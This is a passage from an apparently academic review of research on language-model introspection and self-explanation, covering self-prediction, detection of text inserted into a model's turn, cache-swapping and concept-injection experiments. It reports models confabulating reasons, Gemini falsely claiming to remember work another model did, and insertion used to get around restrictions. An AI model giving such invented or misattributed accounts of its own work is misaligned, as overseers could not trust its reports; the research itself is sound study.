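Hong and Roth are right about this. Suppose the café's assistant explains its answer by saying, "I would have said tea if the note had offered tea." An observer who reads this will predict the assistant's answers very well, but the explanation doesn't describe how the assistant reached them. It might have reasoned about stock or repeated whichever drink the note mentioned.

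The choice of altered questions can also make it hard to tell which feature influenced the model. Mayne and colleagues used real records because artificial edits can produce absurd cases, such as a patient in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. But features in real records often change together. Their employment data contains no executives on low salaries, so whenever a record changes from a low-paid junior employee to an executive, the salary changes too. An explanation based on job title will then predict the new answer as well as one based on salary, even if only the salary influenced the model. Distinguishing the two explanations would require the kind of artificial edit that the researchers avoided.

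A true explanation can also fail the test if the altered question differs too much from the original. Mayne and colleagues take an example from earlier work in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The observer must then predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation may be accurate, but it doesn't mention the weight of a dollar bill.

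### Reporting preferences that experimenters instilled

If researchers train the causes of a model's choices into it, they can compare its report with the causes themselves. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing a condo. The options differed on five attributes, such as ceiling height and natural light, and each attribute had a random weight $w_i$ between −100 and 100. The character chose the option with the higher total

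$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the option's normalised value on attribute $i$. Suppose that quiet has a weight of 80, ceiling height has −40, and the other attributes are equal. A condo with values of 0.5 for quiet and 1.0 for ceiling height scores 40 − 40 = 0. One with 0.2 and 0.1 scores 16 − 4 = 12, so Macbeth buys the noisier condo with the low ceiling.

The researchers fine-tuned each model on 50 choices per character, using data that never included the intended weights. They then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best accounted for those choices. The estimates correlated 0.84 with the intended weights for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked.

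In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without stating a choice. The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, which rules out common sense about condos as the main source. The models couldn't have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because those choices were not in the context.

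In a second round, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested the models on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also raised the correlation for new characters whose preferences nobody had instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. For comparison, Plunkett and colleagues cite about 0.80 as the highest correlation found for people reporting their own weights.

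The café's assistant could not have produced results like these by rereading its instructions, because the causes were in the network's weights and not in the text. Plunkett and colleagues say they don't know whether the models introspected, and that the training on choices may also have instilled a tendency to give matching reports. A model may, for example, have learned something like "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" and used it both to choose and to report. Such a report would still name a real influence on the choice, but the model could give it without inspecting the choice it was making.

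The second round of training may also have taught the models more basic skills, such as how to use a scale from −100 to 100. That could help with new characters even if the models knew no more about their preferences than before. In every case, the models reported a standing preference rather than explaining a particular answer they had already given, and a customer asks for the explanation.

### Whether a model predicts itself better than others can

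A model might also directly predict its own answers to altered questions. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tests for introspection in a broad sense that Lindsey finds too weak. In this sense, introspection is any knowledge of oneself that the training data does not imply. The paper compares how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well a second model, trained on the same examples of that behaviour, predicts it. If the first model predicts itself better, it must be using something besides the examples.

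The researchers ask a model about hypothetical answers. Suppose it would answer "Togo" to the prompt "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji". They ask for the second character of the answer it would give, and the correct reply is "o". Asking for a property of the answer stops the model from just continuing the list. The model must reply without writing any reasoning.

Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common reply. Binder and colleagues then trained them on 30,000 examples and tested them on kinds of prompt that the training had not included. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama with 31.8% accuracy despite its greater general ability. In the other direction, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted it with 36.6%.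 More data didn't help GPT-4o much, as its accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points.

Two further results support the claim that the models used more than their training examples. The examples contained only each model's most likely answers, yet after training, Llama's predictions also reflected how likely its other answers were. For example, a model that names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10% should give "a" a probability of 70% as the second letter. Training Llama on its own behaviour reduced the average error in these probabilities from 23.0 points to 8.7, while a different model trained on Llama's behaviour only reached 21.3. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them to questions about hypothetical answers. Where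 GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, with earlier layers working out the answer it would give and later layers extracting the second letter. Plunkett and colleagues object that this would be a very limited kind of introspection, because it shows what the model would say but not why. But a model that could simulate itself well could run the deletion test on itself, by working out what it would say without the note about surplus coffee. Nobody in this study asked a model to do that, and the ability seems fragile, since the models failed at predictions that depended on longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

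### Self-knowledge or similarity

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025), a separate study from the temperature experiments, gives a different reason why a model might predict itself best. Models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself. GPT-4o differs from Llama in many ways, so it may predict Llama badly just because it generalises differently from the same examples.

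Song, Mahowald and Hu tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, some of them different training runs of the same design. They measured each model's preference between two words or sentences in two ways. The direct measure is the difference between the log-probabilities the model assigns to the two options. If two words have probabilities of 0.44 and 0.33, the difference is log(0.44/0.33), or about 0.29. For the second measure, they asked the model whether option 1 or 2 was better and compared the log-probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". They then correlated each model's replies with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model.

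The grammar experiment used pairs of sentences with a single difference that makes one grammatical and the other ungrammatical. The researchers restricted the main analysis to 294 pairs on which the models disagreed to some extent. A second experiment tested the choice between two next words, using 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, news, grammatical nonsense and random sequences of words. Most models chose the grammatical sentence under either measure, but the correlations between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, even within the same model.

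A model's replies also did not match its own probabilities any better than the similarity between models would predict. In the grammar experiment, they matched the probabilities of another training run of the same design about equally well. This is weak evidence, because a model could have little advantage over a nearly identical one. Dissimilar models provide a stronger test. If a model's replies depended specifically on its own probabilities, a correlation of 0.20 with itself should drop to about 0.10 for a model whose probabilities correlate 0.5 with its own. For unrelated models, the correlation was only 0.03 lower than for a model with itself. The replies seem to depend mostly on what the models have in common, such as general knowledge of English.

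The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues also found little self-knowledge without such training. The dispute is over the self-prediction advantage that appeared after training. Training two runs of the same design on one run's behaviour would settle it. If the second run predicted the first as well as the first predicted itself, similarity would be enough to explain the advantage. The same objection applies to Mayne and colleagues, who took all their borrowed explanations from other model families.

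Lindsey thinks that a language model does model itself better than it models others, because it has access to the abstractions it has learned. But he does not think these experiments show that a model has any explicit awareness of its own processing. On that reading, a model has an advantage because it has the right weights for the job, just as the best way to predict a calculator's output is to use another calculator of the same make.

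Newer studies have mostly failed to find the advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on claims about how each would behave under altered conditions. A model trained on the other's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways across a set of evaluations. Their predictions correlated 0.04 with the truth when they had only an abstract description of the behaviour, 0.24 when they had the exact questions, and 0.19 when they had a record of their past behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same record correlated 0.28. Claude may be a better forecaster, but the models also predicted their own behaviour no better from their own record than from another model's.

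## Experiments that insert text into the model's own turn

An explanation that begins "I said that because" can be true only if the speaker did say it. Suppose someone types "Tea" into the café assistant's turn and a customer asks the assistant why it said that. The true answer is that someone else typed it, and an explanation based on the merits of tea would be wrong, however sensible. Identical text leaves an identical cache whoever wrote it, so a model can judge authorship only by how well the words fit what it would have written. Recent experiments measure how well models do this, and some alter the network's stored results to find out what the judgment depends on.

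### Earlier work on self-recognition

Researchers first asked whether models recognise their own writing, and got conflicting results. Lindsey recounts that Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models could to some extent tell their own outputs from those of people and other models, and that fine-tuning made them very good at it. This ability was associated with a preference for their own outputs. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent self-recognition, because their models picked whichever answer they judged best.

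*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) also summarises a disagreement about the signal involved. Wataoka and colleagues found that models acting as judges prefer unsurprising text regardless of who wrote it. A model's own text is unsurprising to it, so on this account it can favour its own work without recognising it. But Ackerman and Panickssery found that surprise poorly predicted whether one small Llama model would claim to have written a text. They also found a direction in its activations that could be used to make it claim or deny authorship. A model may therefore react to its own text through one process and answer questions about authorship through another.

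### Opinions the model does not hold

To test whether a model notices an insertion, an experimenter needs text that the model would not have written. Trivial preferences suit this better than shocking text, which a model may reject for its content without considering who wrote it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 1,527 either-or questions about trivial preferences, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbuster games, and put each one in seven wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

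The researchers then inserted text that favoured the other option in one of three places. Some insertions were the beginning of a chain of thought, cut off mid-sentence so that the model had to continue reasoning before it answered. Others were the first 15 to 30 words of the answer, also cut off. The rest were a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for one final answer. In the main comparison, the tested model had written the inserted text itself, in a separate conversation where the researchers asked it to argue for that side. Afterwards, they asked the model whether any of its earlier text had been inserted, and it had to reply "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

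They score the replies by balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{P(\text{"me"} \mid \text{own text}) + P(\text{"not me"} \mid \text{inserted text})}{2}.$$

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the model's own text and inserted text, however many examples there are of each. A model that always replied "me" would be right in nearly every ordinary conversation, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. Opus 4.5 never disowned its own text in the control runs and disowned between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, so its balanced accuracy was between 55% and 68%.

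These scores hide a useful asymmetry. If half of all texts are insertions, a reply of "not me" from Opus 4.5 is close to conclusive. A reply of "me" is worth much less. Even at the best detection rate, 35%, the chance that the text is an insertion after all is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.65}{0.5 \times 0.65 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.39.$$

Other models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disowned 89% of the inserted reasoning, while four of the eight models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, almost never disowned any of it.

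When Wang and colleagues let Opus 4.5 reason before its verdict, it caught 95% of the inserted reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was 96%, so the false alarm rate was at most 8%. The wording of the question also mattered, and detection fell below the original level when the question did not mention tampering. In a separate test, models were asked to continue conversations in which an assistant turn had been replaced, and they mentioned tampering less than 1% of the time. A customer who asks "Why tea?" doesn't mention tampering either, so the assistant will probably defend the word even if it could have recognised the insertion when asked about tampering.

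### Going back on an answer without disowning it

Wang and colleagues also recorded whether each model returned to its original preference. One might expect a model to do this when it notices that somebody has put words in its mouth. But across all the models, places and directions of insertion, the correlation between detecting insertions and returning to the original view was only 0.08. The results for Opus 4.5 show how the two came apart:

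| Place of the inserted text | Disowned the text | Disowned it but kept to its opinion | Returned to the original opinion without disowning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

A model can return to its usual answer without detecting that it didn't write the inserted text. If it nearly always prefers wildflowers to lawns, it will tend to say so at the next opportunity. Consistent with this, Opus 4.5 returned to its original answer more often on questions where its preference was more stable, but it was no better at detecting the insertion on those questions.

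The cases in the last column matter most for self-explanation, because the model sometimes explained the answer it was abandoning. In one case, the inserted answer was a manicured lawn rather than a wildflower garden. When asked for a final answer, Opus 4.5 switched to the wildflowers and added, "My first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued." It then said that it had written all of the text. It had never preferred the lawn, so it had no such leaning to report. The remark is a confabulation with a known cause, but a reader would find it modest and believable.

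Opus 4.5 was no better at spotting insertions when they were more objectionable. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions about ethics and about an AI's own conduct. With inserted reasoning, the model returned to its original view 87% of the time, up from 49%, but its balanced accuracy at spotting insertions fell from 67% to 53%. It typically treated the insertion as its own mistake or blamed the question. For example, after an inserted reply condemned someone for waking a niece for school, the model reversed the verdict and said its first response had been overthinking.

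### Style, stray tags and success

When models did disown a text, they often relied on features that were only correlated with authorship, most clearly writing style. Wang and colleagues had other models rephrase the inserted passages while keeping the opinion and the arguments. This multiplied the odds that a model disowned the passage by 4.7 for Opus 4.5 and by 23 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. Whether models went back to their original opinion depended mainly on whether the inserted text argued against it, and rephrasing had essentially no effect.

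Better imitation made the insertions harder to detect. When the researchers gave the writer of the insertions five of the tested model's natural answers to copy, Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. This drop is expected from the "tea" and "coffee" calculation above, in which an inserter who copies the model's probabilities leaves nothing to detect.

At the other extreme, they rewrote the passages in the dialect of a seventeenth-century pirate. Opus 4.5 denied writing 93% of them. DeepSeek V3 accepted essentially all of them, more than 2,000 answers, as its own. Any of these models should assign very low probability to pirate talk in a reply about household preferences, so DeepSeek probably had a signal that the text was unusual but may not have connected it with the question about authorship.

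Hidden formatting affected the results of experiments with longer transcripts. The software that reloaded GPT-5.2's messages mistakenly added a tag containing encoded data to each one. The tested model received the tags, but the researchers' transcript viewer did not show them. Opus 4.5 correctly denied writing one such transcript, citing the tag as evidence because it would not insert hidden data into its replies. This explanation was reasonable, but the tag came from the software fault, not from GPT-5.2. Removing the tags changed Opus 4.5's attribution rate by 24 percentage points on chat transcripts and by 8.5 points in the opposite direction on programming tasks.

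On SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, GPT-5.2 and the Gemini model were also more likely to say that they had written a transcript if the fix had succeeded. In one case, the researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Pro a transcript of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixing a bug and presented it as Gemini's own. Gemini claimed the work, wrote "I remember the whole thinking process," and described the repair in the first person. The description matched the transcript, which Gemini could read, but Gemini had not done the work it claimed to remember. An accurate summary of the steps therefore doesn't show that the model summarizing them carried them out.

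Accuracy on these longer transcripts depended heavily on how the test was set up. Opus 4.5 reached 80% balanced accuracy on the programming tasks with one wording of the question and 52% with another, and on ordinary chats it stayed close to 50%. Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly every programming transcript, including most of its own successful ones. Opus 4.5 also denied writing 88% of transcripts in which an AI agent had misbehaved, but this result is hard to interpret because the researchers had no examples of serious misbehaviour by Opus 4.5 itself for comparison. The model might have denied writing those too.

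The models' stated reasons may suggest which cues they use, but these reasons are self-explanations and need the same checks as any other. Wang and colleagues classified the reasoning in 2,322 cases where Opus 4.5 concluded that there had been tampering. For inserted chains of thought, 97% of these cited an odd structure, chiefly a visible marker that opened the reasoning. For inserted openings, the most common complaint was about style (77%), followed by claims to tastes or experiences that the model said it doesn't have (57%). However, both of the printed examples of genuine reasoning from Opus 4.5 begin with the same visible marker. If the control texts generally did too, the marker could not have distinguished inserted reasoning from genuine reasoning. Deleting the marker and asking again would show whether it mattered.

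### Lower entropy on its own text

G. and Lindsey looked for signs of recognition without asking the model anything. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers to 20 everyday questions, some its own and some from four other chat models, and measured the entropy of its prediction after each token. The entropy was lower on its own answers. All five models showed this pattern when each read the others' answers, so the result can't be due to Llama writing more predictable prose. Instructing all the models to talk like pirates or scientists did not remove the difference.

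G. and Lindsey report that, overall, the entropy of post-trained models on their own output is a quarter to a third of its level on other text. In the comparison between model families, the gap was between 0.1 and 0.4 for models with around 70 billion parameters and close to zero for models with around 2 billion. On the same scale, the choice between tea and coffee has an entropy of 0.33.

The base version of Llama, which had been through only the first stage of training, showed no such gap. This alone is weak evidence, because the answers it read came from the post-trained version. But G. and Lindsey also tested OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model, at four stages of training, each time on text it had written at that stage. The base model again had no lower entropy on its own text. After supervised fine-tuning, the gap appeared when the text was in the assistant's turn, but not when it was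 in the user's turn or outside a conversation. Direct preference optimisation extended the gap to those settings, and reinforcement learning widened it.

This result is surprising because supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation don't require a model to train on text it has just written. G. and Lindsey suggest that the effect might build on itself. Training makes the model more confident when it writes as the assistant, so its text contains fewer surprises, which makes its next predictions more confident still.

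To measure that last step, they took a fixed context and added one token, choosing a likely token in some runs and an unlikely one in others. Let $H$ be the entropy before the token, $S$ the surprise of the token, and $H'$ the entropy of the next prediction. The results roughly followed a straight line:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta.$$

The fraction on the right measures how much more surprising the token was than expected, and $a$ sets how strongly this affects the entropy. The constant $\beta$ is the proportional change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected. In the café example, "coffee" has a probability of 0.9 and "tea" 0.1, and we can use invented values of 0.1 for $a$ and −0.3 for $\beta$. "Coffee" has a surprise of 0.11 against an expected 0.33, so the fraction is about −0.68 and the entropy of the next prediction falls by 37%. For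 "tea" the fraction is about 6.1, and the entropy rises by 31%.

The sensitivity $a$ was similar in a post-trained model answering a chat message, the same model reading web pages, and the base model reading web pages. The constant $\beta$ was near zero for both models on web pages but strongly negative in the chat. When a model samples its own tokens, their surprise equals the entropy on average, so the first term averages to zero and $\beta$ determines the drift in entropy. The entropy therefore tends to fall under chat formatting as long as no unexpected token appears. However, the chat measurements came from the start of the reply, which may behave differently from the middle of a web page.

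Surprise also seems to be a cause of the change. G. and Lindsey found directions in the model's activations that tracked the surprise of the latest token. Pushing the activations towards higher surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing them the other way lowered it.

The experiments show that the network tracks how well each incoming token matches its predictions and acts on the result. "Recognition" is too strong a word for this, because the measurement doesn't require the network to represent the text as its own. A model could in principle use the degree of match to answer a question about authorship, so G. and Lindsey tested whether it does.

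### Replacing what the model stored about the question

G. and Lindsey used pairs of requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". A post-trained Llama given the open request usually chooses one of a few foods, and they argue that it has formed this intention before it writes its first word. The cache at that point is the same on every run, so if different runs produce different foods, the cache can hold only a leaning toward some of them. When they forced the answer to the open request to begin "Haggis is", the rest of the answer had higher entropy than when the same opening followed the request to describe haggis. This happened in all eight subjects they tried, from food to philosophers. In the base model, the entropy was instead lower after the open request.

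In the main test, researchers told Llama there was a 50% chance that they had written the beginning of its response. It had to answer the request, analyse its answer for signs of this, and finish with a verdict. With the open request and the opening "Haggis is", Llama tended to reach the correct verdict. Across the five subjects where it reliably detected short insertions, it gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

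The experimenters then changed only the model's cache of keys and values. They ran the request for haggis separately and saved the keys and values computed at the user's tokens. The two requests had the same number of tokens, so these entries could be swapped one for one. They let the model finish its answer to the open request and, just before the analysis began, replaced the entries at the user's tokens with the saved ones. They left the answer's keys and values unchanged. The model then wrote its analysis and verdict with the altered cache. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four of the five subjects and to 0.16 in the other (chemical elements).

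The swap could also produce a false alarm. The model answered the open request freely and, without interference, correctly reported that nobody had written its opening for it. When the experimenters replaced the stored entries with those from the request for haggis, it reported that its own answer had been inserted. They could cause this error in all eight subjects by timing the swap correctly, but swapping at the first token of the answer worked in only five.

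These reversals cast doubt on the reasons the model gives for its verdicts. In a printed transcript about colours, where the cache was not altered, Llama correctly answered "prefilled" and explained that the first sentence was "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". The instructions had told it to look for such things. But in the swapping experiment the verdict reversed while the wording of the answer stayed the same, so a change in style cannot explain the reversal. The verdict depended on how the answer compared with something stored at the user's tokens.

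G. and Lindsey take that something to be the model's intention. A simpler explanation is possible, because later tokens can read the question only through the keys and values at the user's tokens. If the swap covers every layer, as it appears to, the model analyses its answer much as though the user had asked for haggis. "Haggis is" then looks like a natural opening, and an essay on pizza looks off topic. A model with no stored intention could reach both wrong verdicts by rereading the altered question. The experiment shows that the verdict depends on the cached user turn, but it doesn't distinguish the effect of a plan stored there from the effect of the user's words.

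To test how the verdict relates to entropy, G. and Lindsey divided the effect of the swap into a part along the directions for surprise and entropy and a part in all other directions. Adding only the first part did not change the verdict, while adding only the second reproduced the whole effect. So the signal that makes Llama more confident on its own text does not seem to determine its answer about authorship, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed about the importance of surprise. The late timing of the swap also suggests that the model makes the comparison when it produces a verdict, rather than detecting the mismatch as it writes. These results come from one model, which was well behind the best available in 2026.

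### The word "bread"

An earlier experiment by Lindsey comes closer to separating stored results from visible words, because it did not change the question. He asked Claude models to read a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and immediately say what word came to mind. He then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models usually replied that it was an accident, which was the more accurate of the two options because they had not chosen the word.

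He then repeated the conversation with the same text, but added a vector representing bread to the model's activations while it processed the sentence, before the inserted word (concept injection). This time, Claude Opus 4.1 tended to accept "bread" as what it had meant to say. Over 50 random pairs of sentence and word, the injection reduced the rate at which the model called the word an accident. The reductions were largest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller in many of the other Claude models.

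Two controls rule out simpler explanations. Injecting the vector for a different random word did not have the same effect, so disturbing the network is not enough to make the model accept the inserted word as its own. Lindsey also injected the bread vector after the inserted word, while the model was reading the question about whether it had meant to say it. This did not produce a similar drop in denials either. If the vector worked by making bread seem a generally agreeable topic when the model answered, the later injection should also have worked.

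So the model's verdict depended on whether its activations from before the word matched the word. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads may make this comparison directly, with a query that represents the word in the model's turn and keys that represent what the model had been about to produce. This mechanism could be useful outside the laboratory, because people often insert text to get around a model's restrictions.

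The vector may not amount to an intention. Lindsey describes a range of possibilities, from a model that ignores its earlier predictions and works out afresh what it would have said, to one that looks up the stored prediction. A model between these two might reread the sentence, find bread among the ideas stored with it, and conclude that "bread" was a natural response. The injection would fool that model too. The result rules out only the possibility that the model judges from the words alone, because the words never changed. This is the best evidence in these experiments that some judgments about authorship use stored earlier computation as well as the visible text.

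The stored computation did not help Opus 4.1 explain the word. After accepting "bread", the model made up a reason for having thought of it, then seemed to find the reason bizarre and partly took it back. In another example, the invented reason was more plausible and the model stood by it. The real causes were that an experimenter had typed the word and added a vector, neither of which appeared in the text. The stored computation could suggest that the model had been about to say "bread", but it contained no information about why. The café's assistant could be in the same position after an ordinary answer, able to use its stored computation to tell that it had been about to say "coffee" but not to trace the word back to the note.

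## Experiments that alter the model's internal state

Suppose an experimenter changes some of the numbers inside the café's assistant while it reads the customer's question, then asks whether it noticed anything. If it answers yes more often than it does without the change, the text can't explain the difference, because the text is the same in both cases. Unlike planted hints and inserted answers, which stay in the context where any reader might find them, a concept injected into the activations doesn't appear in the text. The experimenter still knows exactly what it was.

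The usual recipe for a concept vector is a subtraction. For the word "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average over the same request about other words:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = h(\text{bread}) - \text{average of } h(\text{other words}).$$

During the experiment, a multiple of this vector is added to the running total at one layer:

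$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}.$$

With vectors of only three entries, the activations for bread might be (2, 5, 1) and the average (2, 1, 1), so the concept vector is their difference, (0, 4, 0). Adding it at strength $\alpha = 2$ to a state of (3, 0, 2) gives (3, 8, 2). Real vectors have thousands of entries. Lindsey acknowledges that the difference may carry meanings besides the intended one.

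### Detecting an injected thought

In his main test, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He began adding the vector just before the question and continued until the end of the reply. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent and the model said yes, named the right concept, and reported the detection before using the word for it. Without the last condition, the model might have succeeded by noticing odd wording in its own reply, since the injection continued as it wrote.

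Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, but a "yes" followed by the right word is strong evidence of detection in this setting.

Most trials failed, usually because the model denied detecting anything. With "ocean" injected, it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." With "amphitheaters" injected at a later layer, it began a denial, wrote the word by accident, and then reversed the denial. Stronger injections made the model ramble about the concept or write nonsense. Even successful replies included details that could not be verified, such as Orion and the Big Dipper appearing "vividly", and Lindsey vouches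 only for the detection and the name of the concept.

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. However, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that this bias explained the whole apparent effect in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, because injection had the same influence on questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?"

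Opus 4.1 also did much worse without a description of the experiment in the prompt, which a customer asking the assistant about coffee would not give either. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it gave a reply that suggested awareness in 2 of 50 trials.

Lindsey also checked whether models confuse an injected concept with the text they are reading, which was a real possibility because the concept vectors come from activations produced by reading text. He injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. Every model he tested could do both for the same sentence well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. He finds this unsurprising, since middle layers are known to hold more than the literal words. A model can also name the word without recognising that it was injected.

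*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) used a stricter version of this test on models that read images. The model had to report an injection, name the concept as a thought, and leave it out of its description of what it saw. Gemma-3-27B did all three for 33% of new concepts. A comparison prompt asked for the first word that came to mind. Of the models that followed this prompt, only Gemma-3-27B named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts than when given the comparison prompt.

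### An injection that is over before the question

A customer who asks "Why coffee?" is asking about processing that has finished, but Lindsey's main injection was still running when the model read the question. An injection during the question may change how the model understands it, which could affect the result. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoided this problem by injecting only before the question. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a fixed first exchange and added the vector to layers 21 to 42 while the model computed its cache. Then they removed the vector and asked in a second message whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message.

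The words stayed the same, so any difference in the answer had to come through the cache. An explanation of "Coffee" that drew on the original computation would also rely on the cache, so of the injection experiments, this one is the closest to asking a model about its past processing.

The researchers supplied the opening words "The answer is" and measured the probability that "yes" would come next. When the prompt contained only a description of the experiment, the probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. After they added the document containing Janus's argument about the cache and the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probability with an injection rose to 39.9%, and the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.8%.

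The same document worked even better when the prompt falsely said that the researchers had fine-tuned the weights. Balanced accuracy was 84%, compared with 70% for the true description, which suggests that the document didn't help by giving the model accurate information about where to look. The model evidently could not tell what kind of change the researchers had made. Accuracy also reached 84% when the prompt asked a vaguer question, about whether some concept seemed particularly salient, and meaningless filler text replaced the document. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing, so it isn't a set of instructions that every model can follow.

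Injection hardly changed the answers to plain factual questions. It had more effect on questions that tend to confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifting the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points. In several conditions, the shift on these questions was larger than on the question about injection, so some of the effect may be general uncertainty.

General uncertainty would not reveal which concept had been injected, however. When the researchers asked the model to choose from a shuffled list of nine and read its provisional answer at layer 62 of 64, it picked "programming" 99.9% of the time when that was the injected concept, and "death" 89% of the time. It never identified "cats" or "bread". They summarise the result as mutual information, which measures how much the model's choice reveals about the true concept. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts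 would give

$$\log_2 9 \approx 3.17 \text{ bits},$$

and the best prompt gave 1.66 bits. Under that prompt, however, the model was no better than chance at saying whether an injection had occurred. Lederman and Mahowald object that such readings show only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.

Another weakness of the design is that the altered exchange contained the description of the experiment and the document, so the injection also changed how the model processed its instructions. A cleaner design would be to inject the concept into an exchange about something else, such as the café's opening hours, and describe the experiment only afterwards.

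### Noticing that something happened

Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's test on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of usable replies but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. It gave no false alarms in 30 control runs. When it named a specific wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time.

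They conclude that the detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model registers that something is unusual and then guesses what it was. Its wrong guesses did not resemble the right answer, as they should if it had partial access to the content (for example, "rain" for "snow"). The timing also fits this account, since wrong guesses came about 12 words into a reply, while correct ones took up to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often, but for injections at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less. The correct name therefore seems to come largely from the injection steering the reply towards the concept as the model writes.

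This account describes the guesses well, but detection may depend partly on content. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma3-27B detected some concepts far more often than others, and that a linear model could predict 44% of this variation from the concept vectors. A detector can be more sensitive to some concepts than others without identifying which concept is present.

Lederman and Mahowald's controls also show how readily an injected model agrees with strange claims. At one setting, in 29% of replies Qwen said it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it agreed with either claim. At many other layers, though, it was just as likely to say that a different model had been injected as to say that it had been, so the detection rates there can't be taken at face value.

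### Changed inputs and changed activations

A model that detects something unusual may not be able to distinguish a change in its activations from an oddity in the text. Singh and colleagues tested this in May 2026 by adding a condition that changed only the prompt. For example, the prompt stated that the model was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

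When the only choices were an injection or no intervention, models that reproduced Lindsey's result also reported injections after these prompts. This is somewhat reasonable, since the prompts do alter the activations and the models could not choose the text as the cause. A fairer test let the models choose between a change to the text, a change to the activations, and neither. Llama-3.1-70B scored near chance and mostly answered that its activations had changed. Gemma-3-27B mostly answered "neither", and Qwen2.5-72B rarely reported either kind of intervention.

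Singh and colleagues conclude that success on the original test may reflect general anomaly detection. Their result undermines any claim that these models can tell where a disturbance comes from. It is weaker evidence about what information the networks hold, because a model that gives nearly the same answer every time will fail to separate two conditions even if its activations distinguish them. Not every oddity in the text causes a false report, however. Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok." with an out-of-place word such as "Bread." and still found no false reports without an injection.

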